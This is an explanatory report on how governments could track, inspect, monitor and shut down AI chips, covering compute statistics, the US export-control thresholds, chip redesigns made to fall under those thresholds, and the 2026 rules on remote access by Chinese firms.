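# Physical control of AI chips: how location and export rules affect monitoring, inspection and shutdown

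## What does it take to control an AI chip physically?

One way to govern artificial intelligence is to physically control the chips it runs on. Governments, or inspectors acting for several of them, track the chips, monitor how people use them and switch them off if necessary. This approach targets chips because they have to be manufactured, shipped, housed, cooled and supplied with electricity, whereas anyone who holds a trained model can copy the file. The United States already controls chip exports, but much of the rest exists only as proposals and prototypes.

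AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors that do huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. These operations are the bulk of the work in training or running a model. The best-known families are Nvidia's H100 and newer Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. An H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world's AI hardware from public records.

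These chips are rarely used alone. Manufacturers commonly mount eight H100s in one server and stack the servers in racks. Nvidia's newer NVL72 rack holds 72 chips, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). Rows of racks fill a hall, and one or more halls make a data centre. Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings as one AI data centre if they share an operator or hardware owner and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart. Data moves fastest between chips in the same server or rack, more slowly between racks, and slowest between cities.

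Those differences in speed matter a great deal for training a model and much less for using it. To train a large model, a developer splits the training data among many groups of chips. Each group uses its share of the data to calculate how the model's internal numbers, called weights, should change. The groups then pool these proposed changes, called gradients, before taking the next step. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, one full set of gradients is 200 gigabytes, and the groups repeat this exchange many thousands of times. This is why people usually picture training as filling one enormous building, although developers are finding ways to spread the chips out by exchanging results less often.

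Running a finished model, called inference, takes only enough chips to hold the weights and answer quickly, often a single server or rack. Its inputs and outputs are mostly text, at a few bytes per word. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a possible safeguard in which a block of, say, 128 chips can communicate freely internally, but its connection to the outside is limited so that it can carry text but not the gradients exchanged during training. The block could still serve users but would be of little use in a large training run.

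### Measuring chips

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP: the operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 989 × 16 gives roughly 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the same chip runs about twice as fast, so the product hardly changes. (Datasheets often advertise a figure twice as high, which holds only when the chip can skip over zeros in the data. TPP ignores that bonus.)

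The H100-equivalent is the more convenient unit for adding up different chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, calculates it by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7, which has a TPP of around 36,000, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

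H100-equivalents compare chips' rated speeds and leave out memory and the links between chips, which also affect real performance. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A threshold in H100-equivalents would have missed much of the growth in capacity to run agents.

Power is the third quantity, and the easiest to observe from outside. A rough rule is one kilowatt per chip, so 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce AI agreements, uses this figure. It may be a little low. The H100 is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole site draws about twice the rated power of its chips, which would make 14 MW. The rule also becomes outdated as chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that leading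 chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so a building with a fixed power supply can hold more computing capacity with every generation.

### How many there are, and who makes and owns them

By the end of 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Installation takes time, so perhaps 16 million of those H100-equivalents were running; Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives 12 million if the delay is longer. The stock tripled during 2025. If it triples again in 2026, as Epoch AI expected in May, the total will be near 60 million by the end of the year. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

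Five US companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together held 71% of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, as Epoch AI calculates. Google held the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies held just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. A US regulator could reach most of the world's AI capacity by dealing with the five US companies. The rest is harder to reach because it includes many smaller owners and some whom nobody has identified.

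Production is even more concentrated. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips and dominates the advanced packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that authorities could follow every new chip from factory to data centre, and could halt production altogether if necessary. They think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today. The main exception is the Chinese company Huawei, whose Ascend chips are made through a separate manufacturing chain, so a registry that started at TSMC would miss them. Epoch AI estimates that Ascend chips were about 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025.

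### Four things a controller must be able to do

Controlling a chip requires knowing that it exists, where it is and what it is doing, and being able to stop it. Each of these depends on the ones before it. For example, an inspector cannot visit a chip without knowing its address, and nobody can cut the power to a machine they don't know exists.

Factories and sales records are the natural sources for the first task, along with owners' declarations and a search for anything the owners leave out. For the second, Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech method and a high-tech one. In the low-tech method, inspectors count the chips in a building and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This could start at once but requires access to the building. In the high-tech method, chips answer signals from servers at known places, and the response times show roughly how far away the chips are.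 This requires no visit, but it fails if someone extracts the secret key a chip uses to prove its identity.

Finding out what a chip is doing is harder, because the same hardware can train a dangerous model or sort photographs. Proposals range from measuring power and network traffic to rerunning a sample of the work an operator has declared. Stopping a chip is technically the simplest of the four, at least when it is one of thousands in a known building, where an operator can cut the electricity to all of them from one point. Koopmanschap and Barten rely heavily on this, arguing that if every chip sits in a monitored facility, a complete shutdown remains reliable even when every subtler form of monitoring leaves doubts.

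They consider the first task the weak spot. Monitoring covers only the capacity that owners choose to show, unless someone can find the rest, which becomes harder as sites shrink. Controlling production makes this easier, because if every new chip goes straight into a monitored facility, the search for hidden chips has to succeed only once, for those that already exist when an agreement begins.

Scher and Thiergart would track both chips and data centres but rely more on tracking chips. One reason is that the chip supply chain is narrow, while covert data centres are hard to spot. Another is that many small data centres may one day train a model together, and a rule that covers only buildings above a certain size would miss that training run.

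### Where the chip is, where its owner is, where its user is

Koopmanschap and Barten set aside questions of law and sovereignty, which depend on what "location" means. A chip is in one country, but its owner may have its headquarters in a second, and the person whose program runs on it may be in a third.

The governments of the countries where a chip is located, where its owner is headquartered and where its user is based have different powers over it. The host country can send inspectors into the building and disconnect it from the grid. The owner's home country can demand records from the company, fine it or order it to cancel a contract. The user's country can regulate the user but may have no physical access to the chip. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) show how much the parts of the AI supply chain located in a country can differ from those linked to companies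 headquartered there. They link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the supply chain but find only one on Swiss soil. They link companies headquartered in Vietnam to one position but find four on Vietnamese soil. They add that neither kind of link is enough by itself to give a government control.

The company that uses AI chips may not be the one that owns them, even within one country. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than any other developer according to the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but owned very little of that hardware. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, from SpaceXAI, which develops rival models. In both cases, an authority that wanted to know what the chips were doing would have to ask the tenant, but the landlord would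 control the power.

Statistics on the location of AI chips measure either where the chips are or who bought them. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The 5% share for Chinese companies comes from sales data and counts chips by buyer. Because the two figures for China measure different things, the gap between them does not show how many chips were smuggled. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* makes the same distinction for American firms, which often build data centres outside the United States.

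Export controls also give some control over a chip to the government of the country whose technology went into it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), an investigation for the research organisation C4ADS, explains that since 2022 BIS has restricted access by China and some other countries to advanced chips that rely on US inputs and technology. The rules can therefore apply to a chip made in a Taiwanese factory that never passed through the United States.

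An export licence is the government's permission for a particular transfer. Where the rules require one, the seller applies before shipping and states what the goods are, who will receive them and for what purpose. BIS may approve, refuse or attach conditions, and for some destinations it starts from a presumption of refusal. A licence helps only modestly with the four tasks. It leaves a record that the chips exist, an address and a promise about their use, but BIS cannot tell from that record whether the buyer has since moved them. *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner's interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that US policymakers increasingly want a way to check where chips are after delivery, because smugglers have repeatedly evaded the controls.

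### Four settings

The difficulty of the four tasks depends on the kind of site that houses the chips. Large campuses are at one extreme. The biggest that Epoch AI knows of is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW of power for its computing equipment, before cooling. By Epoch AI's count, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. China's sites are smaller. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody can hide a large campus for long, and a handful of companies run most of them. Even so, a public map of large sites leaves out much of the world's capacity. The 86 sites in the database behind Epoch AI's *AI data centers* held an estimated 44% of it in September 2026.

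A rented data hall abroad may be just as visible but much harder to govern. Epoch AI lists two sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, Nusajaya and Kempas, that belong to the company DayOne. In a hall of this type, one firm can run the building, a second can own the chips, and a third, in another country, can use them over the network. Malaysia could send inspectors to the site, and the United States could refuse a licence for the next shipment or put pressure on an American owner, if there is one, but neither government would necessarily know who was using the chips.

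The third setting is a cluster of about 100 chips, the size that a university department or small company might run. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. They draw about 100 kilowatts, no more than many ordinary commercial buildings. Newer hardware takes up even less space, since a single NVL72 rack outperforms 100 H100s. A cluster of this size could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time, but it can run one, and a buyer with enough money could set up dozens of such clusters in different towns.

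The last category is consumer graphics cards, which people buy for games and video editing. They do the same kind of arithmetic as AI accelerators, but usually more slowly and without the fast links that join chips in a data centre, and they plug into an ordinary socket. The world total of 20 million chips excludes them because Epoch AI leaves gaming cards out of its Nvidia figures. Koopmanschap and Barten also exclude them from their study. The omission is reasonable as long as serious AI work needs data-centre hardware, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect better chips, and training methods that need less communication, to move some of that work onto consumer cards. A government that wanted to control those cards would have no list of owners and no single means of shutting them all down.

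## Which AI chips do the export rules cover, and which escape them?

An export licence gives the US government a buyer's name and an address, but sellers need a licence only for chips that the rules define as advanced. The definition depends on a chip's speed, its size and whether the maker sells it for data centres. Chips just outside the definition can do much of the same work, and in 2026 three Chinese companies ordered more than 3 million of them.

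### The thresholds

US export rules list AI chips under code 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them under 4A090. The full wording of 3A090 appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS has since changed which shipments need a licence, most recently in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026), but that rule's opening summary lists no change to the coverage thresholds.

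The definition uses both TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Only silicon with modern, three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area, so a manufacturer cannot lower the density by adding silicon with older transistors to the package. The thresholds for data-centre chips are as follows.

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
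|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 on 814 square millimetres of silicon, a density of about 19, so it falls under 3A090.a on either test. The density test stops manufacturers from avoiding the rule by selling the same silicon in smaller pieces. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 4,000, too low for the TPP test, but its density would still be about 19.

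A data-centre chip falls outside both categories only if it is slow or has a large area relative to its speed. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more would need an area of over 1,500 square millimetres to stay outside them, nearly twice the largest area that a lithography machine normally prints as one chip. In practice, an unlisted single-piece chip must therefore have a TPP below 2,400.

A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most AI accelerators, when someone sells it separately. Code 4A090 adds no speed threshold of its own. A server is on the list if it contains a listed chip, whatever its total speed. Eight chips with a TPP of 1,500 each add up to 12,000, and the server that holds them stays off the list. (A separate control on supercomputers can still apply if the seller knows that the chips are going into one.)

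### Cards for gamers and offices

The rules are much looser for chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". They don't cover such chips below a TPP of 4,800, whatever their density. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card is slightly over that limit, at about 5,300. The RTX 4090 D, which Nvidia produced for the Chinese market, is under it, at about 4,700. The 4090 D has a density of 7.7, so 3A090.a would cover the same silicon if Nvidia marketed it for data centres.

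Cards above 4,800 remain on the list but can qualify for a licence exception, a standing permission to ship without applying for a licence. Two of these exceptions, Notified Advanced Computing and Advanced Computing Authorized, also cover data-centre chips in the slower 3A090.b category. The first requires the seller to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about a shipment in advance, while the second requires no notice. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), Advanced Computing Authorized also covers some transfers between parties inside China, so a card may be able to change hands there without BIS being told.

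The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced, created several more exceptions. The November 2026 rule removed most of that scheme but kept an exception for chip manufacturing, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

### From the A800 to the H20

Chip designers can alter a chip so that it falls outside these definitions. The first version, from October 2022, covered a chip only if it was fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which was an A100 with its link slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and then the H800, an H100 with its link slowed in the same way. Both were still powerful training chips, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained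 its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test and replaced the old definition with the present paragraphs .a and .b, which covered both the A800 and the H800.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100 but with much of the arithmetic switched off. Its TPP of about 2,370 and density of 2.9 fall just below the relevant thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. Because the new definition set no limit on memory or links, Nvidia could keep the H100's full-speed link and give the H20 faster memory and more of it, 96 gigabytes against the original H100's 80. Generating text with a large model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can multiply, so the H20 was much better for inference than you would expect from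 its TPP.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, citing the chip's memory and link speeds. It did not change the published thresholds. That summer it agreed to grant licences, again without changing the control list.

### The H200 and the stock in Hong Kong

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which computes as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory. This time the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a rule to fit existing chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It names AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900, as another example.

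The seller must meet many conditions, some of which protect American customers. Exports must not delay US orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the volume shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample of the chips in the United States before export. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, point out that bringing the chips into the country also lets the government collect a 25% tariff.

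The conditions on the buyer are more useful for physical control. The application must describe the buyer's physical security and its checks on customers, and list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. BIS therefore learns where a batch is supposed to go and who is supposed to use it. Tang and Tran doubt that BIS could confirm much of this afterwards, because buyers can move the chips after they arrive in China and shell companies can hide the real user.

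The relaxed review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre in another country, BIS still starts from a presumption of refusal.

Tang and Tran cite an estimate that these terms would let China buy just under 1 million H200s. By May 2026 the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese firms, but Beijing, wary of relying on American technology, set its own limits. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two people familiar with the matter who said about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, and officials had reportedly said in the summer that total approvals might stay below 200,000.

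Epoch AI's figures imply that Chinese companies held about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the stockpile in Hong Kong would increase that by more than half. The chips probably could not run there, since they alone would draw 420 MW, and whole sites about twice that. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* likewise reports that most licensed chips must stay in Hong Kong and that the city cannot power them.

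US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so BIS considers these chips to be in China already. They are well suited to inspection because they are idle and concentrated in one city. But they are also tempting to move, because by the end of October the price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had travelled through intermediaries and by indirect routes.

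### Three million cards below the line

Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a workstation graphics card, complies with the US export limits. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that the three companies ordered more than 3 million of these cards. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026), the card has 84 gigabytes of memory and as many processing cores as Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, and costs about $11,400.

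If the card is exempt because Nvidia does not sell it for data centres, its TPP must be below 4,800. Three million cards just under that limit would have the combined processing power of about 900,000 H100s, more than the whole stockpile in Hong Kong. The three buyers are among China's largest internet companies and seem very unlikely to use a million cards each in office workstations. But the exemption depends on how Nvidia designs and markets the card, not on how the buyer plans to use it.

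Limited production is holding these sales back. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of the orders, or 150,000 to 300,000 cards. By November, reported orders had reached $70 billion and the share Nvidia could deliver had fallen to about 1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. More factory capacity would remove that limit without any change in the law.

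### What a substitute loses

The table below shows how many of these substitutes, either RTX 4090 D or H20 chips, are needed to match the total TPP of one H100. The figures are rounded from the manufacturer's published specifications.

| | H100 | RTX 4090 D | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP per chip | 15,800 | 4,700 | 2,370 |
| Chips for the same total TPP | 1 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| Memory per chip | 80 GB | 24 GB | 96 GB |
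| Total memory | 80 GB | 81 GB | 640 GB |
| Total memory bandwidth | 3.4 TB/s | 3.4 TB/s | 27 TB/s |
| Fastest link per chip | 900 GB/s | 64 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Total rated power | 700 W | 1,430 W | 2,670 W |

The gaming cards match the H100 on total memory and on the speed of reading it, but each card holds only a small share of that memory, and the links between cards are poor. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s but needs at least six gaming cards. Those cards have to pass intermediate results to each other constantly through links with a fourteenth of the capacity of the H100's.

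Training suffers more. Sending a 100-billion-weight model's 200 gigabytes of gradients one way takes a little under half a second over the H100's link and more than six seconds over the gaming card's, and the delay recurs at every exchange. Methods that exchange results less often would shrink this disadvantage, which hardly exists for small models that fit on a single card.

Matching 100 H100s would take about 340 gaming cards, rated at 143 kilowatts in total, roughly double the H100s' 70 kilowatts. The extra power would raise the electricity bill but would not make the cluster conspicuous.

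The H20 is reduced only in arithmetic speed and power draw, and it has much more memory. Any rule that adds up TPP will therefore underrate it for inference, while a limit on memory or link speed would miss chips with fast arithmetic and weak connections. No single number can rank chips for every kind of work, so wherever BIS sets its TPP limit, some chips below it will be more capable than their TPP indicates.

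### What the government knows about each chip

For anyone trying to find chips later, differences in paperwork matter as much as differences in hardware. When an H200 goes to China under licence, BIS has a record of the customer, a description of the facility and a list of expected remote users. For a gaming card with a total processing performance slightly above 4,800, BIS may have only a notice. For one just below 4,800, it receives neither an application nor a notice. The seller has invoices, but a card that passes through a distributor and a shop can have several owners within a year, and no authority has a reason to record where it ends up.

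An inspector can use the record of the H200 even if it is out of date, because it shows which company to ask. For the unlisted cards, the inspector has no address to start from and would have to find the site through its power use, through tips, or through Nvidia's sales records if a court or the company allows a search.

The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese customers does not close this gap. It adds up the TPP that a data centre, or several linked ones, provides to those customers. But according to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement applies to listed chips and the products that contain them, so a data centre that uses only unlisted cards needs no licence under the rule.

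Export licences also don't cover chips that never leave the United States, where most of the world's capacity is, so even complete licence records would describe only a minority of the world's chips. American regulators can regulate the chips that stay in the country through domestic law, but they would need a separate reporting duty to know where those chips are.

### Chips designed or made in China

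The rules can apply to a Chinese design if a foreign factory makes it with US technology. A factory such as TSMC does not know what a customer will do with a chip and might accept a false description of it. BIS therefore requires factories and packaging firms to presume that any processor made with a 16-nanometre or finer process is a 3A090.a chip for data centres. An approved designer can overcome this presumption by vouching for the chip's performance. The factory or an approved packaging firm can also overcome it by confirming that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. The November 2026 rule removed some of these options for designers in countries that need a licence for advanced chips.

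None of this gives BIS a record of chips that Huawei designs and has made in China, though BIS claims some legal authority over them. *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that in May 2025 BIS warned companies that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked violating US export controls. The warning may deter a firm that does business in the United States, but it is unlikely to make a Chinese company tell BIS where its Ascend chips are.

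China's production of advanced AI chips is modest for now. Tang and Tran's memo implies that its factories would make fewer than 500,000 chips comparable to the H200 in 2026. The memo also describes the H200 as ahead of Chinese chips in software, in networking large clusters and in computing per watt. Their lower efficiency makes sites that use Chinese chips slightly easier to monitor from outside, because those sites draw more power for the same work. But only the Chinese government could compile a register of these chips, so any agreement that depends on one would need China's cooperation.

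### Should the list be longer or shorter?

The commercial argument for controlling fewer chips is that each chip added to the list reduces American firms' sales. Nvidia calls the current limits outdated. The strategic argument is that Chinese companies that build on Nvidia's chips and software will keep needing them, which gives Washington influence over their supply. This second argument is somewhat persuasive for physical control, because American records no longer cover a buyer who switches to Ascend chips.

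But the H200 sales lend little support to the dependence argument. Tang and Tran conclude that the policy eases China's shortage of computing power in the short term but doesn't change its plan to replace American chips. They describe reports that Beijing made some import approvals conditional on buying Chinese chips as well, in a ratio of 70 to 30. They also warn that more monitoring gives buyers another reason to stop buying American chips, so the licence conditions that provide information may also shorten the period in which buyers apply for licences.

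Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions the focus on hardware. It argues that smuggling weakens the controls and that better algorithms let developers do more with fewer or older chips, with DeepSeek as the main example. It proposes adding limits on access to models and cloud computing. DeepSeek is an awkward example, though, because it trained V3 on H800s, which were legal to buy only because the rules' first definition was too narrow. Firms have also ordered 3 million graphics cards and paid triple for servers, which suggests that they still need hardware.

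The case for a longer list is that Nvidia has repeatedly found substitutes for restricted chips. One product fell just outside the 2022 definition and another just outside the 2023 one, and orders for the RTX Pro 5500 exceed what Nvidia can fill. A definition based on what chips can do together, however they are marketed, would leave less room for such substitutes. It would also cover sales to millions of gamers, designers and small firms, and BIS could not sensibly review each one.

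Much of that burden comes from treating a listing as a ban or a trigger for lengthy review. The existing exception for fast gaming cards is lighter, because the seller notifies BIS and no one applies for a licence. If sellers had to give such notice for any order of, say, 1,000 cards or more, including the address where the cards will run, the government would have a record of the Chinese orders of 2026, and people buying a single card for games would be unaffected. A buyer could still split an order among many small companies, so the notice would work best against large firms with reputations to protect.

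## How do the rules treat the country, the owner and the remote user?

Whether a listed chip needs an export licence depends on where it is going, who will own it and, since November 2026, who will use it over a network. The table shows how this works for H100s in three countries, assuming none of the companies is on a US trade blacklist.

| Location of the H100s | Owner | User | Licence needed? |
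|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japanese company | Japanese customers | No |
| Japan | Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Anyone | Yes, because of the owner |
| Japan | Japanese company | Chinese company renting 1,000 chips | Yes, because of the user |
| Japan | Japanese company | Chinese company renting 500 chips | No |
| Malaysia | Malaysian company | Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the country |
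| Malaysia | US company | US customers | No, but the seller must report the shipment |
| Malaysia | US company | Chinese company renting 1,000 chips | Yes, because of the user |
| United States | US company | Chinese company renting 1,000 chips | No, because nobody exports the chips |

BIS introduced these tests one at a time. In October 2022 it began to require licences for China. A year later it extended the requirement to dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and added the owner test. That test covers any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. The list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Chinese companies are the main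 target, so the rest of this section uses them as the example.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the 2026 guidance

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to replace these tests with a worldwide system. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions that depended on the country. Eighteen close partners, such as Japan and Germany, could have kept buying with few limits, while China and the other embargoed countries would have remained almost completely shut out. Most other countries would each have had a quota of 790 million TPP to the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, although cloud companies that met BIS's security standards could have exceeded it. The rule would also have restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed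 models.

The rule dealt with remote users mainly through promises. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, some buyers in the partner countries would have had to certify that they would not transfer chips or rent out access to them outside that group. For shipments totalling more than 253 million TPP, equivalent to about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first chip left.

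BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule. In May 2025, just before that period ended, it announced that it would not enforce the rule, which industry and allied governments had opposed. But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster says it was unclear during that time which parts still applied.

There was some doubt about whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia could now buy H100s without a licence. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that it could not. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), a note on a trade-law blog, explains that the owner test of November 2023 had remained in force and applied to such subsidiaries wherever they were.

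### Why Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

Under the guidance, the Malaysian subsidiary could not buy the H100s, but it could rent them from a Malaysian company that owned them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this gap to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that the export regulations did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud. BIS confirmed that view in 2014. It reasoned that an export happens when someone ships hardware or hands over software or technology. A cloud customer sends in work and receives results, and the chip stays where it is.

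This mattered little in 2009. After 2022, remote access became the main legal way for Chinese companies to use chips they couldn't import, and many leased capacity in South-East Asia.

To close the gap, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in 2024 and a new version in January 2026. The bill would add remote access to the activities BIS can control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so BIS could require a licence for the rental itself.

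The November 2026 rule works within the existing law. The licence is still for moving the chip, but whether one is needed depends on whom the data centre will serve. Wiley Rein concludes in its alert that this greatly narrows the old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. Morrison Foerster calls the government's claims about the legality of some earlier rentals "contestable".

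### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule, in force since November 19, applies to anyone who exports a listed chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a foreign country. They need a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chip will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to a Chinese company. The text by the Bureau of Industry and Security covers direct and indirect access, so renting through a reseller doesn't avoid the requirement. (The text speaks of "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules spoke of AI. An executive order changed the term, and the chips are the same.)

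"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, at one data centre or across linked data centres. Data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as a single system. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS would count those sites together, and to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

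An operator with many small Chinese customers also has to decide whether to count them together. The rule's introduction refers to access for "an entity", which could mean one customer at a time, but Morrison Foerster refers to "companies", so the cautious choice is to count them all together.

The requirement also applies when the use of a chip changes after delivery. If a Japanese operator imports 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers and a year later wants to rent half of them to a Chinese company, it must first get a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. The usual allowance for foreign products with only a small share of US content does not apply, so building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement.

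The rule requires data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold to obtain a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that plans to expand or replace its chips, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it needs.

BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of refusal it applies to Chinese companies that want to own chips abroad. A Chinese company that wants to use H200s in Japan therefore has a better chance of getting permission if it rents them.

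The main exception is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a customer. BIS considers these less dangerous. Some shipments already on their way also have a 30-day grace period.

### How large is 12 million TPP?

A total TPP of 12,000,000 is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 each, or 95 servers with eight chips each. These would draw about 760 kilowatts at one kilowatt per chip, or slightly above 1 megawatt using Epoch AI's higher estimate of the power a whole site needs.

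Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers. Based on Nvidia's published specifications, the B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them are enough, and they fill fewer than five NVL72 racks. The B300 has a TPP of about 60,000 because it is especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic, so 200 are enough, in fewer than three racks. The threshold is set in total computing speed, so it stays the same as chips improve, but the site needed to reach it gets smaller.

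Commercial data centres are far larger than this threshold. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW, an average of 200 MW each. A Chinese company would cross the threshold by renting about half a percent of an average site.

The threshold is also tiny next to sites that train frontier models, such as Colossus 2, which has almost 2,000 times as much capacity. But 760 chips are still useful. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which are as fast as H100s at arithmetic. A company with 760 of them could repeat that run in about five months. V3 dates from 2024 and is well behind today's best models, so the threshold blocks frontier training at a single site but allows smaller models and a lot of inference.

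### Five more countries

Until November 2026, a Malaysian or Singaporean company could import H100s without a licence as long as it had no Chinese parent company. Now every shipment of listed chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil needs a licence unless an exclusion applies, regardless of how many chips it contains or who will use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Secretary of Commerce can add others.

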